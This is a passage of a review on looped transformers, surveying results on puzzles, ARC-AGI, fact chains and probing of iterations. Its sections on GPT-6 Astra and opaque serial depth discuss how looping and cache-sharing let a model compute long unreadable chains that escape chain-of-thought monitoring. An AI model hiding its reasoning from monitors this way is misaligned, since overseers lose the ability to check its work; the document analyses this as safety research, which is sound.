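The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore lab Sapient, relies on this shortcut. It has 27 million parameters in two four-layer transformer modules, one fast and one slow. The fast module updates twice for each update of the slow one. After two of these cycles, the model produces a complete answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid, rather than one token at a time. An outer loop feeds the state back in for up to 16 rounds, and training scores the answer and adjusts the weights after each round. Researchers train a separate copy for each kind of puzzle, and *Hierarchical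 Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that 1,000 examples are enough.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, doubted that HRM reaches a fixed point, because HRM applies the shortcut after only four updates, when the state is still changing. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does not assume a fixed point. It has a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters (5 million in its best Sudoku version), and its state consists of a current answer and working notes. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it does this three times per round.

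Training propagates errors back through all seven updates of the last repetition instead of only the final step, which raised accuracy on hard Sudokus from 56.5% to 87.4%. A four-layer network with fewer repetitions, and so a similar depth, reached only 79.5%. Adding distinct layers made this model worse, which fits poorly with the view that looping is just a substitute for them that uses fewer parameters.

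Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, went back to fixed points and tried to make sure that the model reaches them. At each iteration their Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) mixes a scaled-down copy of its state with the input, which keeps the numbers from growing without limit. It also uses the damping from the square-root example, and lowers η whenever the gap hasn't shrunk for several iterations. The model stops when the relative gap falls below a threshold, so it doesn't need a trained halting unit like Graves's. (*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) runs the same solver but holds every state at length 1, so that it cannot grow.)

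These are the scores that Movahedi and colleagues list, with two attempts per puzzle on ARC-AGI and one elsewhere:

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudokus | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (version with attention) | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| FPRM | 7 million | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |

FPRM also adjusts its number of iterations to the problem. When the task was to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles, it ran more iterations on longer series. After training on series of length 32, it got 98.1% right at length 128 on one of the task's two versions. It did not learn the method that needs only about log₂ *n* iterations, although Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped layer can carry it out. FPRM's developers tested it only on algorithmic tasks, and they say nobody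 has yet shown that such abilities carry over to language.

### Shared and separate weights at the same depth

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) provide the most direct evidence that sharing weights changes what a model learns. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, they trained an ordinary stack of 42 blocks on hard Sudokus, then a pair of blocks looped 21 times, and then added parts until they had a model like TRM.

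| Network | Parameters | Blocks run | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 different blocks | 105.6 million | 42 | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, looped | 5.0 million | 42 | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| 2 blocks, looped 16 times as long, trained with an outer loop | 5.0 million | 672 | 94.9% | 74.7% |

The first two networks have the same depth and fit the training puzzles equally well, but the looped one does far better on puzzles it hasn't seen. Separate fast and slow modules like HRM's added less than two points to the last figure.

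The ordinary stack may have memorised its training set, since it has 21 times as many parameters and the benchmark provides only 1,000 training puzzles. With far more training data, the 24-layer stack in Saunshi and colleagues' comparison beat the looped model on everything except the reasoning primitives. But scarce data is probably not the whole explanation. *Looped Actor* trains a game-playing model on 900,000 puzzles from Boxoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The looped version solved about twice as many puzzles as an unlooped one with 16 times the parameters.

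Huang and colleagues explain the advantage of looping with attractors, which are states or small regions that nearby states move toward. A well-trained loop has an attractor at the correct solution, but it may also have false ones, like −3.162 in the square-root example. They therefore trained their own model from random starting states and added a little noise at each iteration. It solved 86.4% of the Sudokus with 16 outer iterations, the number used in training, and 93.0% with 64. When they ran it from 128 different starting states and combined the results, it solved 99.8%.

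With this training, the run that settled most completely was usually right. Settling was a less reliable sign of a correct answer in a plain TRM, because the model could settle firmly on a wrong grid.

However, Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM's error falls smoothly over the rounds only when averaged over many puzzles. On a single hard puzzle, the error typically drops quickly to a moderate level, stays there for many rounds, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. HRM can also damage a finished answer. On Sudokus with only one row or one cell left blank, it kept to a stable solution about 75% of the time, and it failed some puzzles with a single blank cell. Ren and Liu conclude that the model is guessing rather than reasoning, and that each round is another attempt to reach a fixed point.

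"Guessing" may be too strong, since the hidden state could be making progress while the error in the output stays flat. But the results do rule out the simple explanation that each round fills in a few more cells correctly. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed the failures on nearly finished grids and raised overall accuracy from 55.0% to 59.9%.

### What produced the ARC-AGI scores

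HRM and TRM attracted attention mainly for their results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9%. Her paper won first place in the 2025 paper awards of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark.

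Frontier models have since far outscored the small models and now solve most of ARC-AGI-1, so the small models' scores are no longer evidence that a loop can do something large models can't. We also can't learn much from the comparison about unwritten reasoning in large models, because they generally write out long solutions to such puzzles before answering.

For HRM, the organisation published its own investigation in August 2025. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, using puzzles that are not public. It then takes the system apart:

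- An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in place of HRM's two modules, came within about five points of it. This transformer still ran inside the outer loop, so the result counts against the fast and slow modules and not against looping.
- Going from one round of the outer loop to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.
- A model trained with up to 16 rounds but allowed only one at test time still beat a model trained with a single round by more than 15 points.
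- Training only on the example pairs of the 400 puzzles in the test, without 560 other puzzles, still gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full set.

The last result reflects how HRM receives a puzzle. Training on the puzzle's example pairs attaches the rule to an identification number, and at test time the model gets only this number and the new grid. TRM works the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero when the number was replaced with a blank or random one. The model therefore finds the rule mostly while training adjusts its weights, before the loop runs on the test grid.

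They also read out TRM's answer after every step of its recursion. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first step and reached 40.5% after the fourth, the last one used in training. Further steps didn't change it. Majority voting over 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle mattered more, since a single run on the original puzzle scored only 29.25%.

On ARC-AGI, the loop seems to help mainly by making training more effective, and the finished model barely needs it. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model trained to reach a fixed point. During training, the model's first proposal moved so close to the fixed point that the solver soon needed only its minimum number of iterations. On Sudoku, by contrast, more iterations at test time clearly help.

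### Mathematics and everyday knowledge

If repeated layers refine a state while new layers add knowledge, looping should help with calculation and do little for recalling facts. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (Frey, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a 12-layer language model of about 200 million parameters, trained on 14 billion tokens. Each layer could repeat up to three, five or seven times and learned when to stop. The paper compares this model with an ordinary 36-layer model, which uses about as much computation as 12 layers run three times.

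| Model | Parameters | Maths, bits per byte (lower is better) | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 200 million | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| 12 layers, up to 3 iterations each | 200 million | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| 12 layers, up to 7 iterations each | 200 million | 1.659 | 49.8% |
| 12 layers, up to 3 iterations each, with memory banks | 210 million | 1.616 | 51.1% |
| 36 layers | 332 million | 1.801 | 52.3% |

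With up to three iterations, bits per byte on maths improved by 22%. This measure is based on the probability the model assigns to the text of the right answer, so it can improve without the model solving any more problems. The 22% is therefore not a gain in correct answers, though The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reported it as a 22 percent higher score. Frey and colleagues chose the measure because models this small can score near zero on ordinary maths tests, and they acknowledge that it limits what they can claim about reasoning.

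Still, the looped model's figure is 6.4% better than the 36-layer model's, even though the 36-layer model has more parameters and uses a similar amount of compute. If iterations merely stood in for layers, the looped model should at best tie.

Looping improved everyday knowledge by only 2.4 points, about half the gain from tripling the number of layers. To supply the missing capacity, Frey and colleagues added memory banks of learned vectors that a layer can look up, with 1,024 for each layer and another 512 shared by all layers. The best of three versions raised everyday knowledge to 51.1%, closing a little under half of the remaining gap to the 36-layer model. The other two scored 48.1% and 47.2%, below the looped model without memory. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, so each of the eight tests probably had 128 questions, and a one-point difference in the average could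 easily be chance. The evidence that memory banks narrow the knowledge gap is therefore weak, although all three versions did improve on maths.

*RecurTrace* (2026) also finds that, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, models with plain looping predict text slightly worse than a baseline with the same budget. They do slightly better than the baseline when the looped block can access a memory of its earlier iterations.

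### What a loop can hold

The argument for a separate mechanism depends on treating the block as a single operation, but in most looped language models the block contains several. Huginn repeats four different layers and Ouro at least 24, so each iteration is a sequence of different operations with its own stored knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues' simulation theorem describes the extreme case, in which the block does something different at every iteration. The layers in Frey and colleagues' model also specialised without being explicitly made to. Later layers repeated more than early ones and drew more on their memory banks.

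Settling at a fixed point doesn't imply refinement either. Take the five-hop question again, and let the state hold a letter and the number of hops left. The block follows one arrow and subtracts one from the count, unless the count is zero, in which case it changes nothing. The state then goes through

(B, 5) → (D, 4) → (E, 3) → (C, 2) → (A, 1) → (F, 0) → (F, 0)

and stays there. (F, 0) is a fixed point, and a rule that waits for the state to stop moving would halt the loop in the right place. Yet every state before it is a separate step of reasoning, and none is a draft of F. *RecurTrace* treats such chains as fixed-point problems too, and on them plain looping kept working slightly better than the version with memory when the loop ran much longer. A fixed point describes where a loop ends up, and two loops that both end at one can get there in entirely different ways.

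Oscillation that looks useless can also be part of the computation. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studied the oscillation that FPRM's damping is meant to suppress. Removing the oscillating component once the state was close to a solution made the model settle sooner on the same answer, but repeatedly suppressing it before the answer had stabilised made the model do worse. The early oscillation evidently contributes something, though this experiment doesn't show whether it carries distinct reasoning steps.

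*Looped Actor* comes closer to showing what the iterations contain. On puzzles it went on to solve, its Boxoban model ran more iterations when more pushes remained. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a hidden state, also predicted the best future pushes more accurately with each iteration. This pattern could appear whether the loop extends a plan one push at a time or refines a rough version of the whole plan. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether probes can read the nearest pushes before the distant ones, and then altering an early push in the hidden state to see whether the later ones change.

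## The case that frontier models have begun to loop as well

Both sides of the dispute over whether a loop resembles a deep stack assume that frontier models are deep stacks. If some frontier models also loop, a small looped model is a scaled-down version of the same design, and findings about its iterations may apply to them directly. So far, one company has confirmed releasing a looped commercial model, and that model is fairly small. The claim that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that started the discussion, also loops is based on a press report.

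### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay from the following day, says the report likened the technique to Geiping and colleagues' design and added that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that the looping covers part of the architecture. Most later coverage repeats this one report without adding a source. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety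 to date".

A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is the firmest public fact about Astra's design, but it doesn't show whether the model loops.

Pachocki's limit also allows a wide range of depths. OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4, but if it had 100, the rough figure that Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives for modern frontier models, Astra could run anything from 50 layers to 200. An ordinary stack of 120 layers would fit, and so would 50 layers run twice or four times. *How concerned should we be* guesses three to four iterations, assuming that Astra stores somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 but at least half as many. With half as many, four iterations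 would bring Astra exactly to the limit, though nothing shows that OpenAI went that far.

Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may also understate the increase in depth. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were plausibly as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

Some people look for signs of a loop in Astra's behavior. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) notes that the model appears to write out less of its reasoning, and according to OpenAI's system card, its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Redwood Research considers this consistent with a deeper architecture but acknowledges that the cause is unclear. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts the connection. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation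 of his article, summarizes his argument that stronger models need less text because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, and nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable. Both explanations predict shorter reasoning, so its length can't show which one is correct.

In November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki reports how well successive models predict unseen text. The log-perplexity (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. These scores can't show whether a model loops, because Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model whose layers nearly repeated, and it predicted text as well as an ordinary one. Astra may no longer be OpenAI's newest model, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*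 discusses a GPT-6.2.

### Looping at other companies

On 20 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weights model that it describes as looped. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) lists 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for any one token, or 5.4 billion if repeated layers are counted each time they run. The model has 24 layers. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, the first six and last six run once and the middle 12 run three times, so the model runs 48 layers per token.

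The company also released a research version whose number of passes can vary. More passes raised its scores on tests that require working through long inputs, but not on tests of factual knowledge, which matches what Saunshi and colleagues found. The length of task it could manage without written reasoning, called its time horizon, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. With more passes, its written reasoning grew shorter but stayed legible. These are the developer's own measurements, but they compare the same model at different numbers of passes, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for Astra. They make it more plausible that a loop shortened Astra's written reasoning, but they don't show that Astra has a loop.

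Inkling 2 Mini is not a frontier model. Artificial Analysis's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) scores it at 20 on its general index, compared with 28 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Thinking Machines says the loop lets the model reach answers in fewer tokens, but Inkling 2 Mini used about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, an unrelated model with the same index score. By Artificial Analysis's rough measure, it still needed about a third as much computation as Qwen3.8 27B.

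The evidence about the other leading laboratories is much weaker. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news article, repeats a TechCrunch story, which cites The Information, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. This does not establish that either laboratory uses it.

A rumour that Anthropic's Claude Mythos is looped goes back to at least May. Wang (2026), in *The Looped Transformer Moment*, calls it speculation but finds it consistent with Mythos's score of 80% on the longest version of GraphWalks BFS, a test of tracing connections through a network. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7%. Thinking Machines found that more passes help on this test, but many other differences between the two models could also have raised the score.

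### Counting opaque serial depth

A model that can do more sequential computation between two readable tokens can take more steps without writing them down. Anyone reading its reasoning would then see only the results of those steps.

This is the quantity that opaque serial depth measures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first mark some points in the computation as readable, including the prompt and the output. For each readable point *u*, they consider the function *f<sub>u</sub>* that computes it from the readable points before it. Then

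$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \text{Depth}(f_u)$$

where Depth is the serial depth of that function. In an ordinary transformer every written token is readable, so the longest unreadable stretch is a single forward pass, even in an answer of 10,000 tokens.

Their count for Gemma 3 1B shows how the steps in a pass add up. Its vectors have 1,152 numbers, so multiplying one by a weight matrix costs 12 steps, one for all the multiplications at once and 11 for the sums (log₂ 1,152, rounded up). A layer whose attention covers the last 512 tokens comes to 169:

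| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations, at 17 each | 68 |
| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

The model has 22 of these layers. Four more layers attend to the whole input and take 181 steps each at the maximum length. Reading the input token, applying the final normalisation and producing the output add another 48 steps, for a total of 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

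In a loop, each extra iteration adds the depth of the repeated layers. If *D*₁ is the depth with one iteration and *D*<sub>core</sub> that of the shared block, then with *T* iterations

$$D_T = D_1 + (T-1) D_{\text{core}}$$

Suppose a designer looped six consecutive layers of Gemma 3 1B, five with short attention and one with full attention. One pass through these layers takes 5 × 169 + 181 = 1,026 steps. Leaving out any adapter, the model's depth would be 5,516 steps with two iterations, 7,568 with four and 36,296 with 32, all with the same parameters. Doubling the width of every layer instead would add many parameters but only about 210 steps, because each sum needs just one more round.

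Sheffield and colleagues' version of the measure, which Redwood Research published, defines readability more specifically. A token counts as readable if the model learned its meaning from human-readable data and nobody has since changed the model to use that token for another kind of data. Ordinary written reasoning therefore qualifies even if later training garbles it. This rule lets a company calculate a model's depth before training it, though it may seem too generous.

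The Redwood version also permits any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. Several small steps can then merge, and Gemma 3 1B comes out at 1,954 instead of 4,490. Raw counts from the two methods are therefore not comparable, but the ratio between two models counted in the same way should be more informative. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and input length *S*, the Redwood count is roughly

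$$L \times (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

and repeating the whole pass *k* times multiplies it by *k*.

Depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take, but those steps need not be reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has a high step count largely because of a normalisation procedure that contributes 12,200 steps across its layers. Each run of that procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any meaningful reasoning. Redwood Research regards the inclusion of these steps as a flaw in its own measure.

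### Running 32 layers twice or 64 layers once

By the formula above, a layer of width 8,192 with an input of 131,072 tokens takes 86 steps. Running 64 such layers once takes 5,504 steps, the same as running 32 of them twice. *How concerned should we be* uses this equivalence to argue that total depth matters for monitoring, whether it comes from distinct layers or repeated ones. It also guesses that the looped version is slightly easier to monitor, because shared weights restrict what it can compute.

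This is right as a claim about capability, since two passes through 32 layers can't compute anything that 64 layers couldn't. But the Sudoku and Boxoban experiments suggest that a looped model and a 64-layer model often learn different computations.

However, the number of iterations isn't necessarily fixed. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low but could easily turn up. Deepening an ordinary 64-layer model requires adding and training new layers. With a looped model, a developer can do most of the training at a low number of iterations, which takes less compute, and then try running more, perhaps after a little extra training.

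Some looped models can use more iterations than they usually had in training. Huginn can use 64, twice its training average. The research version of Inkling 2 Mini never trained with more than five, but it kept improving on a test of serial reasoning up to ten. Both models, however, were trained with varying numbers of iterations. Ouro ended its training at four, and its accuracy on olympiad problems roughly halved at eight. Whether Astra could use more iterations, if it loops at all, therefore depends on how OpenAI trained it.

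Greenblatt is also concerned about the next model. Redwood Research finds that depth in open models has grown only with about the fourth root of active parameters. At the current growth in training computation, depth doubles every three to four years. A second pass through all the layers doubles it immediately, and a third or fourth pass adds more, all without new parameters.

It is hard to say how much depth would be too much. *How concerned should we be* cites a criterion from the safety researcher Fabien Roger, under which a model counts as reasoning mainly in text if no unreadable path exceeds 100,000 operations in a row. He estimates that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, which would permit 250 passes. But by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' stricter accounting, Gemma 3 27B uses up to 11,662 steps per pass, so a ninth pass would exceed the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety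 researcher, rejects such thresholds altogether. Experts in circuit complexity have told him that a limit on depth gives little assurance unless it is very low. If Irving is right, staying within a factor of two of GPT-4 keeps Astra close to existing models but doesn't guarantee much about what either model can do without showing it in text.

### Depth that builds up in the attention cache

The comparison with 64 layers also assumes that the chain of computation starts afresh at every token, as it does in an ordinary transformer. From earlier positions, layer 30 reads only what layer 30 stored in the attention cache. Information can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but it can return to layer 1 only as a written token.

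A looped model that keeps a separate cache for every iteration has the same limit, because iteration 1 reads only what iteration 1 stored. It also needs ten times the memory for ten iterations. Geiping and colleagues describe saving some of this memory by having later iterations overwrite the entries of earlier ones.

Suppose a model runs ten iterations and has five cache slots. Iterations 1 and 6 share the first slot, 2 and 7 the second, and so on up to 5 and 10. When the model finishes a token, the first slot holds what iteration 6 put there. The next token's first iteration reads that slot, and so starts with a result that already has six iterations of computation behind it. Nine more iterations bring the chain to 15, and the token after that can build on it in turn:

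| Token | Chain at iteration 1 | Chain at iteration 6 | Chain at iteration 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2nd | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 3rd | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 100th | 496 | 501 | 505 |

With ten slots, the last column would be 10 in every row. With five, the chain can reach 5(*n* + 1) iterations after *n* tokens. The model still writes a readable token each time, but the chain bypasses these tokens through the cache, so it adds to the opaque serial depth by either definition. Even a model with only four iterations and two slots would add two iterations to the chain per token.

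This is an upper limit on what the design allows, and a model may use little of it. Training normally processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so it doesn't train a model to pass a chain along in this way. Sharing can also do harm, as it did in Nanbeige4.2-3B, and it saves less memory in a model with only a few iterations.

Still, Pachocki's wording leaves unclear whether his "computation graph" covers a whole answer or only the production of one token. His statement rules out any build-up of this kind only if the graph covers the whole answer.

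### A few iterations against 32

Even if the report about Astra is correct, Huginn is a poor miniature of it. The larger looped models that developers have described all use few iterations of many layers:

| Model | Layers stored | Layers in the loop | Iterations | Layers run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
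| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 12 | 3 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | Unpublished, if any | 3 or 4, by one guess | Half to twice GPT-4's, if layers track depth |

Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, also makes only two passes. If Astra runs 50 layers twice, one iteration is half of its computation, whereas in Huginn one iteration is four layers out of 132. A single iteration of Astra could then contain a long series of different operations, much like a pass through an ordinary model, and nothing would repeat until the second pass.

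The ideas about refinement and fixed points also suit Huginn better. A state has little time to settle in two or three passes, so a rule that stops the loop once the state has settled would make little difference. What Huginn does between its tenth and thirtieth iterations also has no direct counterpart in a model that stops after the third. Ouro and Inkling 2 Mini are closer in design to what The Information described, and researchers who want a small version of Astra should probably start with them.

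## Does each iteration of the loop carry out a reasoning step?

Small looped models would be most useful as proxies if each iteration carried out one step of reasoning. Researchers could then measure the length of a chain of reasoning by counting iterations, and learn what each step was by reading the hidden state after it. But a model that runs 32 iterations might do all its reasoning in the first three, or reach its answers without forming any intermediate results.

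Artificial tasks give the clearest evidence, because the experimenter knows what the steps are. Suppose the arrow question uses a bigger ring and asks for eight hops instead of five. Call the starting letter node 0 and the letters after it nodes 1 to 8. A looped model could get to node 8 in at least three ways:

| Method | Iterations for 8 hops | Iterations for 16 hops | Nodes reached before the answer to the 8-hop question |
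|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per iteration | 8 | 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Doubling the distance each time | 3 | 4 | 2, 4 |
| Memorised shortcut | 1 | 1 | None |

As in the five-hop example, doubling joins arrows into longer ones, and the third iteration makes eight-hop arrows. A shortcut is any rule that gives the answer without going through the chain, such as remembering it from training. A model might also make two or three hops in every iteration, since an iteration usually contains several layers. That would still be step-by-step reasoning, but unlike with doubling, twice as many hops would take about twice as many iterations.

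### Chains of memorised facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small looped models on chains of facts about invented entities. An everyday equivalent is "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", which requires finding John Lennon first and Yoko Ono second. The prompt contains only the first entity and the list of relations, so the model has to recall every fact from its weights. (In the arrow question, the facts are in the prompt.)

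The first experiment used two-hop questions about 2,000 entities. The training data included all 40,000 single facts but omitted 5% of them from its two-hop questions. Each test question required combining two of these omitted facts. A four-layer transformer run once failed completely, and so did an ordinary eight-layer one. The same four layers looped twice learned the task after about 7,000 passes through the data. With four iterations, they needed only about 2,000.

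The difference seems to come from where each model stores its facts. An ordinary transformer has to look up the second fact in a later layer than the first, but nothing in training makes it store a fact in its later layers if it has only seen that fact alone. The looped model's second iteration uses the same weights as the first, so it can look up the same facts. Using the logit lens, Kohli and colleagues saw that the ordinary model found the intermediate entity on these questions, but only from about the seventh of its eight layers, too late to look up the second fact.

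The second experiment used longer chains over 200 entities and 10 relations. Training began with two hops and added another whenever the model reached 95% accuracy. A model with six iterations learned chains of 13 hops, and one with eight iterations learned 16. Neither could handle longer chains with the number of iterations used in training, but with more iterations at test time, the first reached 17 hops and the second reached 24. Models trained with four or fewer iterations gained nothing from extra ones, and ordinary models of 8, 16 and 24 layers could not handle chains longer than those they had learned.

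Extra iterations helped only up to a point. After that, the model's confidence in the right answer fell steadily, an effect researchers call overthinking. Overthinking was milder in a model trained with a random number of iterations.

A model that covers 16 hops in eight iterations must average two hops per iteration. The results look more like a fairly steady number of hops per iteration than a doubling of distance each time. A model that doubled its distance every iteration would cover 256 hops in eight iterations and wouldn't need extra iterations to get from 16 hops to 24.

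Kohli and colleagues also found a shortcut in an earlier version of their data, where models trained on up to 40 hops did well even at 80. They took a 60-hop question and replaced its hidden states, one position at a time, with those from another question. Only the states near the end of the list of relations mattered. In that dataset, several entities could lead to the same next entity, so paths from different starting points merged, and the last few relations nearly determined the answer. The high score at 80 hops was therefore not evidence of very deep reasoning. They then changed the data so that each relation takes different entities to different entities, which keeps paths from merging and forces the model to use the whole chain.

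*DiscoLoop* (2026) checks for a simpler kind of memorisation by testing whether the answer to a two-hop training question can be read out after the first iteration. If it can, the model has probably memorised the answer rather than working through both hops. According to the paper, looping itself works against such one-iteration shortcuts.

### Probing a ring of arrows

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used almost exactly the arrow question. The prompt lists the arrows of a 16-node ring in random order and asks for the node up to 15 hops after a given one. Nothing in training told the models which nodes lie in between. Afterwards, the researchers trained probes on the hidden state after each layer, and counted a node as readable if a probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points above that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. They compared three looped models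 that all run 32 layers:

| Looped model | Pace on 8-hop questions | Answer readable by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 iterations | About one hop per iteration | Iteration 12 |
| 4 layers, 8 iterations | About one hop per iteration, after a slow start | Iteration 8 |
| 8 layers, 4 iterations | Several hops per iteration | Iteration 4 |

The three models need a similar number of layers per hop. The model with a two-layer block uses about 24 layers for eight hops, and the other two use up to 32, so each hop takes about three or four layers. An iteration therefore corresponds to one hop only when the block has about that many layers.

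The model with 16 iterations didn't take the backward shortcut, which would have needed only four hops on 12-hop questions. Probes could decode all 12 forward nodes, but not the three nodes on the backward path.

Not every training run produced such a clear sequence. One run of the 16-iteration model answered 99% of the 8-hop questions correctly, although nodes 2 to 7 never became readable. The model may have used another method, or stored the nodes in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

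This looped model would have been a poor proxy for locating the reasoning steps in an ordinary model. The ordinary model, a stack of 32 different layers with eight times the loop's parameters, never learned the task at the learning rate used for the loops. At a lower rate, it succeeded in four runs out of five, while the four-layer loop succeeded in all five. On four-hop questions, the looped model reached node 1 by layer 8 and the other nodes at intervals of a few layers. In the ordinary model, almost nothing was readable before layer 25, and then the intermediate nodes and the answer appeared in quick succession.

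The burst doesn't always occur in an ordinary stack, though. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 to predict the next token, the two runs that learned the task reached the nodes more gradually.

### How the number of iterations sets the pace

The pace of a loop may depend mostly on how many iterations it had in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, tested this with lists of shuffles. At each position in the list, the model has to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. The researchers varied the number of iterations allowed for a list of length *n* and measured how many more positions the model solved with each one. These are the results for shuffles of four items, with the number of iterations that each pace implies for a list of eight:

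| Iterations in training | Positions solved per iteration | Iterations for a list of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2*n* | 0.5 | 16 |
| *n* | 1.0 | 8 |
| *n*/2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| *n*/4 | 4.0 | 2 |

The models carried out only as many reasoning steps per iteration as their training required. A model learns to carry out one step per iteration when its training provides as many iterations as there are steps. All of the models repeat a block of two layers, so the number of layers per step isn't fixed either.

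A looped layer can in principle combine *n* shuffles much faster, in about log₂ *n* iterations, by doubling. Zhang and colleagues trained some models with only about log₂ *n* + 3 iterations, which is eight for 32 shuffles and enough for doubling. These models still worked along the list at about two positions per iteration and ran out of iterations before the end. For lists of 32, one group of models got 69% of positions right with eight iterations and 97% with 16, but only 78% with 48, another case of overthinking.

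Trained looped transformers can probably learn something like doubling on other tasks, as Saunshi and colleagues' 32-hop result suggests. But researchers who tracked the intermediate results have mostly found that the model advances by about the same number of steps in each iteration, and that this number depends on training.

### Reading Huginn's iterations

The models in these experiments have at most about 30 million parameters, and each learned a single task made up of explicit steps. Ordinary text doesn't come with a correct intermediate result for every step, so a language model might use its iterations differently.

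*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* tested Huginn on arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, with instructions to give only the answer. With 16 iterations, Huginn got 19% right. The researchers selected 67 correctly answered problems whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. They converted the hidden state in each iteration into a ranking of all possible next tokens. If Huginn computes the 6 first and uses it to get the 7, then 6 should reach the top of the ranking before 7.

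Instead, both digits rose quickly during the first few iterations, with the final result generally ahead. The one hint of more structure was that the two digits swapped places around iteration 6 in most examples, which could mean that the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer. The researchers didn't investigate this further, and they say their results don't rule out hidden steps.

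Their other result, which doesn't depend on any readout, is the stronger evidence that Huginn's iterations don't replace a written chain of thought. On GSM8K without written working, Huginn scored 3.1% with four iterations, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written working, it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking. If every iteration added a usable reasoning step, going from four to 32 should have raised the score far more.

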